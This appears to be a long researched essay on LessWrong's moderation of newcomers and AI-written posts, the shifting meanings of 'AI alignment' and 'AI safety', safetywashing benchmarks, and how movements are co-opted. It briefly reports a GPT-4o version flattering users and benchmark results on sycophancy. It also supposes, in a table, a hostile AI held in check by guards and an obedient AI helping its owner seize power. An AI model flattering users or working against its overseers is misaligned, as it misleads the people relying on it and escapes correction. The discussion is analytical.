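These numbers are invented, and on a real forum many newcomers would get bored and leave long before the forum reached the figures in the last row. Still, a forum might cope with rising numbers of newcomers for years and then fail suddenly. A short burst of newcomers is much less dangerous. If 200 people join in one month and the rate then returns to 20, the number of learners (ignoring crowding) rises from 120 to 300 and is back at 120 six months later.

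### Older accounts of decline

The best-known real case is Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Every September, new students got access through their universities and broke the local rules until the regulars taught them. In 1993 and 1994, commercial services such as AOL began giving their customers access all year round. In terms of the calculation, the yearly burst of newcomers became a permanently higher rate of arrival, so the regulars never caught up. Users called this the Eternal September.

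Yudkowsky's "Well-Kept Gardens Die by Pacifism", written in 2009 soon after LessWrong opened, describes how online communities decline as their best contributors leave. A tiresome commenter makes the discussion a little less pleasant, and a few of the best contributors go elsewhere. Their absence makes the discussion worse, so more people leave. Yudkowsky blamed members who regarded all moderation as censorship, and urged readers to vote bad comments down. One persistent nuisance can start this kind of decline, even without an influx of new members.

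Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs" had described a different kind of departure. When a group suffers a shock, such as a failed prophecy, its most sceptical members tend to leave first. They had been restraining the others, so the remaining group is more extreme. Yudkowsky therefore advised groups to tolerate dissenters well beyond the point where expelling them seems justified. Anyone who wants to follow both essays has to distinguish nuisances from dissenters, which is hard because many people are a bit of both.

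In a 2015 essay on subcultures, the writer David Chapman described a third group of arrivals, opportunists. Creators and devoted fans build a scene, and casual members of the public then come to enjoy it. Chapman guessed that about six casual members for each creator or devoted fan was ideal and that more than ten would exhaust the people doing the work. The crowd attracts the opportunists, who simplify the product to win money or status from it. On LessWrong, they would be writers who court a large audience, and they could do more harm than confused beginners.

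These accounts rest on anecdote and observation, and none of their authors measured the quality of discussion before and after a change.

### Spring 2023

On 4 April 2023, Arnold told LessWrong's readers in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* to expect heavier moderation, especially of newer users. ChatGPT had been out for four months, and Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* had appeared the week before. Arnold thought that new users seemed more "filtered for 'interest in discussing AI'" than for accepting any particular standards of discussion, a shift that had been under way for years but had become much more extreme in the past few months. Another moderator, who posts as Ruby, pointed out that people had previously tended to find the site through related blogs or AI research, which made them more likely to fit in. If so, the newcomers in 2023 were more numerous and also had more to learn.

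Arnold announced two rules. A new user's comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and users would need a minimum amount of karma, probably between 1 and 10, to vote. Karma is the points users earn from other people's votes. Limiting votes makes sense if newcomers learn by imitation, because they would use scores to judge which comments to imitate.

Arnold compared LessWrong to a university, which has room for undergraduates but doesn't admit everyone. Arnold advised people whose posts on AI fell short to read for about 16 hours, spend about four hours thinking about a question they couldn't yet answer, and then write up the result. This wasn't a condition of entry, but Arnold was "basically happy" to lose people who seemed confused and wouldn't do the work.

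Ruby drafted an explanation for people whose submissions the moderators had turned down. The common reasons were that a submission:

- ignored well-known replies and objections;
- was badly reasoned;
- was hard to read;
- said too little to justify a whole post;
- was rude or hostile.

Arnold drafted a list of mistakes that newcomers commonly made. Many proposed telling an AI to do something that sounded helpful, without explaining how to make it do so. They had heard that AI might be dangerous, but not that developers cannot reliably give it the goals they intend, which is the second of the five claims in the AI risk argument. Others had read about the *TIME* article and came to say that the forum was a doomsday cult. Arnold thought this was a fairly reasonable first reaction to an extreme-sounding claim, but the moderators had seen it many times.

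Ruby also explained why the standard should depend on the number of newcomers, using a scale from 0 (spam) to 7 (the work of top researchers). The moderators had been accepting almost everything at level 2 (decently written or at least earnest) and above. They now wanted a standard between 2.5 and 4, and would raise it further if more newcomers arrived. A standard of 4 would exclude beginners' questions. Ruby expected to make mistakes at any level, but a stricter standard turns away more good newcomers, and Ruby thought this worth accepting only if there were enough bad ones to swamp the site.

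In May the team opened a public list of everything it had rejected, usually with a reason. In June it introduced automatic limits on how often some people could post, according to *LW Moderation*, LessWrong's list of its posts about moderation.

### Did the discussion get worse?

There is much better evidence for the influx than for a decline in quality. Arnold's announcement gave no counts of sign-ups or bad posts. Later that month, Ruby described the increase in beginners' questions as real but "not overwhelming yet", and said much of the team's work was meant to get ahead of the problem. The team was debating whether activity would double or quintuple by the end of the year. One user hadn't noticed many beginners' questions. Another thought average quality seemed to have fallen over the years and wanted contributions held to "80-100% of the sequences level".

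In late 2024, Habryka's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* reported that many of LessWrong's metrics had peaked in 2023 and that the "spike is now over", although activity was still four to five times its 2017 level. So the 2023 growth looks more like the one-month burst in the toy calculation than like an Eternal September. The new rules may have discouraged some people from posting, but they can hardly explain why fewer people visited.

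Moderation work rose, and in April 2023 it took a couple of person-hours a day while the same small team was building new tools. But this doesn't show that readers saw worse comments, and if the filter worked, they may have seen better ones. To find out whether quality changed, independent judges could rate random samples of accepted and rejected comments from before and after April 2023, without knowing the dates.

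Karma is a poor substitute for such ratings because, as Arnold admitted, people often vote for silly reasons and give their highest scores in threads about quarrels. It still offers some evidence from November 2025, when Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, hosted 41 writers who had to publish every day. They produced 212 of the site's 748 posts that month, and their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's. Readers may have favored writers they knew, but a sudden increase in posts evidently need not lower a forum's scores if the writers are suitable.

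LessWrong's most serious decline came well before ChatGPT. *Data Analysis of LW*, an earlier study of the site's records, found that the number of comments had not recovered from "The Great Decline of 2015-2017", although other measures had. People had left the site, which is closer to Yudkowsky's neglected garden than to Usenet. Before that decline, one user had damaged the old site by harassing others with mass downvotes, and a moderator banned that user in 2014.

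### Good criticism and bad

The moderators worried about groupthink. Arnold wrote that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism", but also that much of the criticism was careless or repeated old arguments. Ruby advised critics to attack the reasons for a common view as well as the view itself. The team applied its standards to both sides, and Arnold's list of weak submissions included posts arguing that AI alignment was doomed, a view he didn't strongly disagree with.

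One commenter said that challenges to the forum's basic assumptions should be welcome, and distinguished them from announcements that people can just unplug a dangerous computer. The distinction is sensible, but a newcomer can't easily know which arguments are old when the Sequences alone are so long. People who have read all of the Sequences may also be less likely to notice a mistake that runs through them.

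A user who also worked in academia wrote that LessWrong's members had a double standard. They resented universities for ignoring them because they lacked credentials, but demanded their own kind of credentials from newcomers who might know other useful things. Explaining the basics to outsiders can also expose problems with those basics. Ruby answered that members can explain things when newcomers are few relative to the existing community, but not when they threaten to overwhelm it.

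The public list of rejected content lets anyone check the moderators' judgment. One reader, replying to the list's announcement, *[New] Rejected Content Section*, reported finding an article in Chinese, a video message to Yudkowsky and a post by someone who heard voices at night. The reader also found beginners' questions and mediocre stories about AI, which would have been welcome once a month but not every day. The reader respected the moderators more afterwards, though regular members probably share the moderators' tastes.

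A mid-2025 snapshot of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* shows nine rejected comments. One rejection looks less reassuring, because the comment offered material from an AI safety course the writer had taught at Princeton, which seems worth having. Another comment disagreed with most of the forum but gave no argument. It compared fear of AI to a grandmother's belief that a tiny man was singing inside her radio. Nine comments are far too few to estimate how often the moderators make mistakes.

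People rejected by LessWrong are seldom heard on the site. One of them complained on the EA Forum, in *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, that a personal blog would not have brought any feedback, and asked how many others LessWrong had turned away in the same way. The writer was willing to hear that the ideas were crazy but wanted an explanation they could understand. A newcomer whose early posts had been downvoted, however, told Ruby that a clear rejection would have been easier to bear.

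Posting limits can also restrict people who don't deserve it. In 2023 a moderator lifted one user's limit after rereading their comments and finding them mostly fine. A commenter on Arnold's announcement had sensibly proposed testing any automatic limit on the early comments of people who later became valued contributors, and abandoning it if it would have silenced them.

The most disputed loss, which had little to do with newcomers, came in August 2025, when Habryka banned Said Achmiz, a prolific critic of other people's posts, for three years. According to *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for seven years trying to turn Achmiz into a good commenter. Zack M. Davis replied at length in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), writing that there was no better critic to have around when one might be fooling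 oneself, and that the ban contradicted the site's stated values. Another user had asked which top authors Achmiz had driven away. Yudkowsky's two essays give opposite advice here, and which one applies depends on whether the site lost more from Achmiz's comments or from the ban.

### When AI does the writing

According to Habryka, by 2025 chatbots were directing hundreds to thousands of people a day to LessWrong as a good place to discuss AI, and were helping them write their posts. The site had almost twice as many visitors that year as in earlier years, and submissions of new content more than tripled. Rejections jumped in March, which Habryka blamed on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users. In the mid-2025 snapshot, the moderators had turned down eight of the ten rejected posts because an AI had written them or seemed to have.

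People who post a chatbot's essay get little of the practice at reasoning and writing that usually teaches members the forum's norms, so they may never learn them. Moderators also find it harder to spot confused thinking, because it no longer shows in the prose. Readers still need ten minutes to assess an essay that took a minute to produce.

The first rules, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, barred first-time writers from including any AI-written text. Established users had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that they had enforced the rules fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

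In early 2026, LessWrong's moderators replaced their earlier LLM policy with the one in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must now put AI-written or heavily AI-edited text in labelled blocks. Software now automatically rejects posts by established members too if too much unlabelled text looks machine-written. Authors may still use AI for light editing and research help. The moderators reasoned that readers want to know what a person believes, and that an author should be able to say why they are confident of a claim.

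Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, objected that several of his popular posts would need the label. He dictates a draft, has an AI tidy it and edits the result, and said he would rather have broken the rule or published elsewhere than label those posts as AI-written. The moderators replied that the posts were fine because their detector had scored them all zero. That answer was reasonable for Nanda but confusing for anyone trying to follow the written rule. Exempting trusted members wouldn't solve the problem, because Habryka had found that many of them also misjudged how much of their text was their own.

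The EA Forum tried relying on authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed needlessly, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming that they had edited it substantially. In July 2026 the forum switched to labelling posts automatically. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader described seeing perhaps 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly by brand-new users. The reader wanted to give real newcomers a chance, but said that just reading the titles "makes me want to leave". Decline begins this way in Yudkowsky's garden analogy, though a single complaint doesn't show that many readers are leaving.

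It isn't clear whether Coxon's widely shared warning in September 2026 brought LessWrong another wave of newcomers like that of 2023. The site's list of moderation posts shows no emergency measures after the warning, as its latest entry is Davis's essay from May 2026. This is only weak evidence that there was no wave, because the site was already screening every newcomer's first post and may not have needed new measures.

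## How the terms "AI alignment" and "AI safety" changed meaning

People worried about extinction first used "AI alignment", and for a time "AI safety", to mean keeping a highly capable AI under human control. Both terms now cover much more. A company may call a chatbot aligned because customers like its answers, and its safety team may work on hate speech or child protection. This gradual change in a term's meaning as new groups take it up is called semantic drift. It can happen without any misunderstanding, because each group may use the term clearly and consistently in its own way. LessWrong's moderators can decide who posts on their site, but nobody controls how people use these terms elsewhere.

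David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal and a founding research director at the British government's AI institute, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thought the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

### From "Friendly AI" to aligned chatbots

Yudkowsky's early name for the goal was "Friendly AI". *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, dates the field's more standard vocabulary to the 2000s, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom were prominent researchers in it. MIRI meant "Friendly AI" to cover the whole technical problem of making a powerful AI safe and possible to direct. But the word "friendly" suggested that the only difficulty was giving a machine good values, so MIRI wanted a more neutral term. MIRI and Stuart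 Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed on "alignment". A MIRI research agenda from late 2014 called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals.

Russell and Yudkowsky agreed on the word "alignment" but not on its meaning. Russell wrote about "value alignment", the match between a machine's objectives and human values. On Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas, Yudkowsky defined alignment much more broadly, as developing advanced AI in a way that makes running it lead to good outcomes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that this definition would include most of AI ethics and even some work on making AI more capable.

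In 2018 Christiano proposed a narrower definition of alignment. Christiano later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI aligned in this sense "is trying to do what you want it to do". An assistant that buys you apples because it wrongly thinks you prefer them to oranges is still aligned by this definition. Christiano came to call this "intent alignment" to avoid confusion, but didn't always use the narrower definition. *AI alignment topics*, Christiano's undated call for funding proposals, defines alignment as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests".

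OpenAI brought the word into product development in January 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People compared the model's answers, and OpenAI trained it to give the kind they preferred. This is close to Christiano's idea, since the aim was a system that does what its users want. But a high rating is evidence only that someone liked an answer. The three meanings come apart in cases like these:

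| Case | Does it try to do what its operator wants? | Does running it lead to good outcomes? | Do people rate its answers highly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-meaning assistant makes a disastrous mistake | Yes | No | Not once they notice |
| An obedient system helps its owner seize power | Yes | No | The owner does |
| A hostile system does useful work because guards prevent anything else | No | Yes, while the guards succeed | Yes |

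A hostile system matters most to the argument about AI risk, but ratings wouldn't expose one. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* complains that researchers set out to prevent extinction and ended up "building a product that people will pay for".

The terms never had one agreed meaning for the public to corrupt. By 2018, the broad and narrow definitions already conflicted among people who read one another's essays and argued about them at length. Such exchanges rank very high in Vaughan's model, but they still didn't produce a common definition.

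### A broad word to attract allies

The term "AI safety" became broader partly by design. According to Krueger, people worried about extinction adopted it around 2015 and tried to gain legitimacy by including problems such as how to stop self-driving cars from crashing. The standard example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and others, 2016), which concerned "unintended and harmful behavior" from badly designed systems (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini, *What Is AI Safety?*, 2025). That description covers both a robot that knocks over a vase and one that ends civilisation, so an engineer could work on AI safety without accepting any argument about extinction.

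Krueger thinks the plan partly worked. Yarin Gal, who was also a founding research director at the British institute, called his own field "AI safety" but didn't apply the label "existential safety" to himself. A narrower name might have kept Gal away, but with the broader one, Krueger's community could no longer tell from a colleague's job title whether he shared its main concern.

Some researchers argue that the meaning of "AI safety" has narrowed instead. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, place AI safety in a long tradition of engineering that includes aircraft and medicines, and argue that recent discussion has reduced it to existential risk. They reviewed 383 papers, found up to November 2023, and the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. Their method favoured a broad result, because they searched for "robust" and "align" as well as "safe", and left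 out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the writing on extinction appears. Still, they kept only papers that gave a clear need for safe AI as a motive, so many people evidently had good reason to use the word without having taken it from MIRI.

### Companies and product work

A company that already has a safety team is likely to make it responsible for the next harm its products cause. OpenAI is the best-documented example of how this changed a company's language. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025.

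| Year | "Safe" or "safety" | "Alignment" | "Ethics" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 121 | 5 | 2 |
| 2021 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| 2022 | 64 | 57 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 37 | 1 |
| 2024 | 687 | 40 | 7 |
| 2025, to July | 322 | 18 | 3 |

These are raw counts, so some of the increase may reflect more publishing. The phrases around the word are more informative. In 2019 many of them referred to Safety Gym, a software environment for testing how systems learn without causing accidents. From 2020 to 2022 they included "safety bounty" and "safety incident", and by 2025 "safety check" and "safety testing". Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's website combined related concerns, such as governance, security and transparency, into a single story about safety. They cite, among other articles, the company's 2024 commitment on child safety.

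Word counts can't establish what a word meant. In the same articles, OpenAI used "policy" a similar number of times in 2017 (143) and 2024 (122), but in 2017 it mostly meant the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions, while in 2024 it often meant rules for users or proposals to governments. The meaning of "alignment" could have changed in a similar way without the counts showing it.

### Safetywashing

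Once safety is good for a company's reputation, the company has a reason to present ordinary capability progress as safety progress, a practice called safetywashing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, tested how easily standard benchmarks would allow this in *Safetywashing*.

They started with the scores of 26 chatbots on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. From these they calculated the single weighted combination of tests that best separated strong models from weak ones. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in scores, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings were identical, and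 a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Topic | Benchmark | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7 |
| Alignment with human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2 |
| Supervising AI on tasks people can't easily judge | QuALITY | 88.8 |
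| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5 |
| Harmful behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low. A company could therefore raise its score on most of the first five benchmarks about as reliably by training a bigger model as by doing safety research. Sycophancy, however, got worse as models became more capable, so reducing it would need separate work.

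An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If a more capable model repeats fewer falsehoods, its users are better off. But the improvement would probably have come anyway, so it is a poor reason to fund a safety team or to trust a company. The study covered chatbots available in 2024, and the correlations may differ for today's much stronger models.

The results don't fit the usual complaint about dilution. The main bias benchmarks measured something largely separate from capability, even though people who think "safety" has become too broad often point to bias as an example. Research on supervising very capable AI is much closer to the original concern and, according to Ren and colleagues, was popular with effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but its benchmarks were among the worst at separating safety from capability. People can mistake capability for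 safety even when they understand the argument about extinction and care about it.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found 2,182 on safety. Interpretability (the study of how a model works inside), deliberate attacks on models and alignment training made up 72 per cent of these. Only 28, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. This count exaggerates the neglect of extinction risk, since many people study interpretability to detect deceptive systems, and much research on scheming appears outside conferences. Of the safety papers, 93.8 per cent relied on automated metrics. Such metrics do not necessarily measure capability, but relying on them so heavily makes the choice of benchmark very important.

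Transformer uses "safety-washing" in a second sense, to describe companies that warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the ones who can be trusted to build the technology. That charge is about motives, so a benchmark study can't test it.

### Critics and governments

Critics have objected to both terms for opposing reasons. The Gradient considered "alignment" too commercial. Snoswell (2023), in *What is 'AI alignment'?*, considered it too speculative and complained that Silicon Valley's talk of alignment overlooked concrete safety issues such as bias, misuse and labour exploitation. Silva argues that "safety" leaves out harm to Black people, and reports that only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. By contrast, Krueger says that the Trump administration and technology interests used the association of "safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss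 concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction.

Governments could respond by changing the name. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Meyer (2025) writes that it was originally concerned with chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over a superintelligent AI, with some attention to misinformation and bias. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes covered. It would study weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

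Ministers presented this as a clarification. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start has been on security", according to Fortune (2025). In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, technology experts objected to the shift from safety to national security. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, warned about the government institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and argued that the most advanced AI models could themselves threaten national security.

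The British institute's change of name from "safety" to "security" was mixed news for people worried about extinction. The change removed some of the topics that had broadened "safety", but it added ordinary crime. The statement to Parliament, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), also kept the possibility that risks might come "from the models themselves". Researchers who distinguish the two words would expect to find that topic under "safety". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), for example, classifies unintended harm, including existential threats, as a safety problem.

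The American change went further, at least on paper. The US AI Safety Institute's stated purpose was to advance "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), criticises "censorship and regulations" and directs the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It doesn't mention loss of control, and it refers to covert behaviour only in AI systems made by America's adversaries.

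Some supporters of the old institute were relieved. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reports a reaction that called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". There was some reason to think so, since by late 2025, according to Transformer, CAISI's head of safety was Christiano, who had given alignment its narrow definition. An agency's name is poor evidence of what its staff work on, though it affects which work they can easily defend to a minister.

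### Attempts to hold or replace the words

Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, and Krueger tried to separate "existential safety" from safety in general in a 2020 paper. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) supported the distinction soon afterwards. Specialists still use the term, and it appears in the title of the history of the field mentioned earlier. Its two weaknesses are that "existential" also covers disasters that humanity survives with its prospects ruined, and that people tend to shorten the phrase to "AI safety". Krueger reports that many now use "AI safety" to mean existential safety again, so the effort may have succeeded even without the word "existential".

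"AI notkilleveryoneism" was a more aggressive attempt at a term that would keep its meaning, since it was hard to apply to work on making chatbots polite. But a post published by MIRI (2023) refers to an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", with the old word in brackets to explain the new one. Some people who took the danger seriously also avoided the term because they weren't confident that a misaligned AI would kill everyone. A term that nobody can dilute may be one that few institutions, including governments, will adopt.

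Campaigners have also turned to "superintelligence", as MIRI does when it calls for a halt. The word makes clear what they fear, but it names a kind of machine, so it can't replace the name of a research field. It conveys the first claim of the AI risk argument, that AI may come to exceed human abilities, but none of the other four. Companies use the word too. Ilya Sutskever named his new company Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs a year later.

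Krueger thinks the confusing uses of "safety" haven't spoiled the discussion too badly, but the sequel, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, calls "alignment" a "dangerous word". This may be because "safety" sounds vague, so people ask what it covers, whereas "alignment" sounds like a technical property that a system either has or lacks.

### Precision against legitimacy

Critics of broad terms argue that they make mistakes easy. A minister who hears that a model is aligned may think its makers have solved the problem of instilling the intended goals, when they have only made its answers more popular. A donor who wants to prevent extinction may pay for research that companies would have done anyway. None of the studies described here traced grants, so they don't show how much money was misdirected, if any. Funders can also guard against this without agreeing on what the terms mean. Christiano's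 call for proposals defined alignment loosely, but it would exclude most safetywashing because it asked for work that addressed existential risk and advanced alignment more than AI in general.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad meaning. They think a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They say many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat bias or privacy as marginal. In their view, dropping the boundary between such topics and the rest of AI safety would let people judge each project by how much harm it prevents. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that tying safety to extinction may drive away useful researchers and lead people who reject forecasts of extinction to resist safety measures.

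This argument is persuasive about who should be welcome in the field, but less so about what to call things. A donor comparing two projects on their merits still needs to know which harm each one addresses, and a single word for all harms doesn't help. The shared vocabulary hasn't brought the researchers together either. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two. Both camps talk about alignment, but safety researchers treat it mainly as a problem of control and ethicists mainly as a problem of justice. They have few chances to notice the difference because they so rarely work together.

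The field has gained legitimacy, but it is hard to attribute this to the terms used for it. Krueger told Transformer that most academics had until recently regarded alignment as "very fringe". Using the same fairly narrow definition throughout, Silva found that safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. So research on highly capable systems grew too, and the broad label didn't grow only by absorbing other topics. But ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period and would have drawn researchers to the subject under almost any name.

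### Did publicity cause the drift?

Judging by the dates, the mass media did little to change the meaning of "alignment". The chatbot meaning came from a company's research programme, and journalists could only repeat it. Researchers already disagreed about the word by 2018, and OpenAI's use of it rose from 4 mentions in 2021 to 57 in 2022. ChatGPT came out only on 30 November 2022, and the best-known public warnings followed in 2023.

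The evidence on "safety" is less clear. Its advocates broadened the term around 2015, long before most of the public had heard of it. OpenAI's mentions of it then rose sixfold between 2022 and 2023, when the company's products and the warnings about AI both became famous, so yearly counts can't separate their effects. Publicity probably contributed to the renamings of 2025. Kyle wrote that the new name matched "public expectations", and politicians would have had little reason to attack or avoid a word that voters didn't know. But without the public alarm of 2023, governments might not have created the institutes that were later renamed.

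A better test would take dated samples from research papers, company announcements and newspapers, and have readers judge what the word meant in each use. If newspapers changed first, publicity would be the likelier cause. Wilfley and colleagues counted words, while Silva sorted papers into categories, as did Roytburg and Miller, so none of these studies can show who changed the meaning first. On present evidence, the meaning of "alignment" would have changed even if the community had refused every interview, because the researchers and companies who changed it were reading the research papers.

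## How growing movements lose or keep their central aim

A movement can also lose its aim when everyone uses its words correctly. Officials may adopt its methods for their own purposes, or allies who understand it well may put something else first. In co-optation, outside institutions or allies take up a movement's language or people and redirect its aims. *How organizational research can avoid the pitfalls of a co-optation perspective* quotes a stricter definition, in which opponents adopt some of the content of a movement's arguments "while subverting its intent".

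Research on social movements suggests a rough sequence by which a movement loses its central aim. Each step can look like success to the people taking it. First, an institution under pressure starts using the movement's language, often because it finds some of the ideas useful. It invites the movement's leaders in, and they gain meetings, grants and jobs. The leaders then soften the demands that would jeopardize this access. Newcomers join in support of the softer demands, while people who wanted the original ones leave or give up, until nobody in the movement still argues for the original aim.

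### Community mediation and the courts

In *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation*, Coy and Hedeen (2005) used the history of community mediation in the United States to develop a more detailed model, with four stages and several steps in each. In community mediation, trained volunteers help people in a dispute reach their own agreement. The movement began in the late 1970s as an alternative to courts, which its founders considered slow, costly and unresponsive. Many of them also wanted social justice and local control over how people settle conflicts. Over the next 25 years, mediation centres became more institutionalised, and the court system co-opted them to varying degrees.

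Divisions within the community mediation movement probably made it easier for courts to adopt only some of its aims. Harrington and Merry, in *Ideological Production*, found three competing visions of community mediation. Their supporters disagreed about what "community" justice meant but shared a commitment to settling disputes by consent. A court could therefore adopt settlement by consent, which also reduced its caseload, and leave the rest.

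Access came mainly through referrals and money, the two links that Resolution Systems Institute's *How Courts and Community Mediation Work Together* uses to describe the relationship between courts and mediation centres. Some courts send cases to a centre without paying for them. New York's centres handled 29,292 cases in the year to March 2004, according to the Office of Alternative Dispute Resolution Programs' *New York Community Dispute Resolution Centers Program 2003-2004 Annual Report* (2004). About half of the referrals came from courts, and the Family Court's share of the caseload had risen from 9 to 23 per cent in six years. Centres that get so many of their cases from courts can't easily campaign against them.

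Reporting requirements can change what an organisation tries to do. New York's report gives the share of mediated or conciliated cases that ended in agreement (83 per cent), which is much easier to measure than whether a neighbourhood has gained control over its own disputes. *Ambivalent Agents*, a study of organisations promoting social mobility in England, identifies similar mechanisms: dependence on funders, work organised around metrics, and professionalised governance.

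Community mediation still achieved a lot. *The Evolution and Evaluation of Community Mediation* (Hedeen, 2004) cites an estimate of 100,000 conflicts a year, most of them handled by volunteers. Founders who wanted quicker and cheaper settlements could be pleased with that, but those who wanted an alternative to the courts had helped to build something closer to an extension of the court system.

Working with institutions doesn't always lead to co-optation. Smith Stegen (2008), in *Consciousness or Co-optation*, concludes that taking part in government institutions led to the co-optation of Australia's Indigenous movement, while Ecuador's avoided it. People who lose a good-faith argument about priorities can also find it convenient to call the result co-optation, as the next case shows.

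### Fair trade coffee

When fair trade coffee began in 1988, companies that wanted the label had to buy from cooperatives of small farmers and pay at least a fixed minimum price, however far the world price fell. Campaigners wanted to sell more of the coffee because every extra bag helped farmers, and large companies could sell far more than church shops. In 2000 Starbucks agreed to stock fair trade coffee after activists threatened to protest at its cafés. By 2009 it was buying about 40 million pounds of fair trade coffee a year, roughly a tenth of all the coffee it bought.

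The guaranteed minimum price weakened as the market grew. For washed arabica, the main grade, it stayed at about $1.26 a pound from the late 1980s until 2007. American consumer prices rose by around 70 per cent in that time, so the guarantee lost about two-fifths of its real value, although nobody had decided to cut it.

The open break came in 2011, when the American certifier, Fair Trade USA, announced that it would leave the international system and certify coffee from plantations too. Equal Exchange, the country's oldest fair trade coffee company, responded in May 2012 with a full-page newspaper advertisement. It used the advertisement to ask Green Mountain Coffee, then the world's largest buyer of certified coffee, to stop supporting Fair Trade USA, according to The Nation's *The Brawl Over Fair Trade Coffee*.

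Fair Trade USA argued that hired pickers and farmers outside cooperatives also needed help, and were often poorer than cooperative members. This was a serious argument about whom fair trade was for, but Fair Trade USA could decide the question alone, and it earned fees on the volume it certified. Jaffee (2012) argues that when a movement's main tool is a label, co-optation happens mostly through weaker standards. Shoppers can't see that change by looking at the packet.

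### Organic farming

Organic farmers in the United States gave up control of their label differently, by asking the government for a national standard. Congress ordered one in 1990. The Department of Agriculture's first draft, published in 1997, did not rule out genetically modified crops, irradiation or sewage sludge. More than 275,000 people commented, and the department excluded all three before the rules took effect in 2002.

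That campaign worked partly because the three practices were easy to name and ban. The organic rules mainly govern what farmers may use on crops and animals, and they leave out much else that early organic farmers valued, such as small mixed farms selling to people nearby. A large grower could replace banned chemicals with permitted ones and change little else. Sales of organic food rose from about $1 billion in 1990 to nearly $27 billion in 2010. Julie Guthman, a geographer who studied organic growers in California, found that many of them farmed much as their conventional neighbours did.

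The rules for animals show how much depends on wording. Dairy cows had to have "access to pasture", but the original rules didn't specify how much, and some very large dairies kept their herds mostly in feedlots. In 2010 the department added a requirement that cows graze for at least 120 days a year and get at least 30 per cent of their feed from pasture during the grazing season. Hens had to have access to the outdoors, and some large egg producers met this requirement with a roofed porch. The department issued a rule against such porches in January 2017, withdrew it a year later under a new administration, and issued another in 2023.

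### A ban without exceptions

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines grew without softening its demand. Six organisations launched it in 1992, and by 1997 it had more than 1,000 member groups in about 60 countries. They included doctors, veterans, mine clearers and human rights lawyers, who had different reasons for joining and other priorities, but all called for a total ban on anti-personnel mines.

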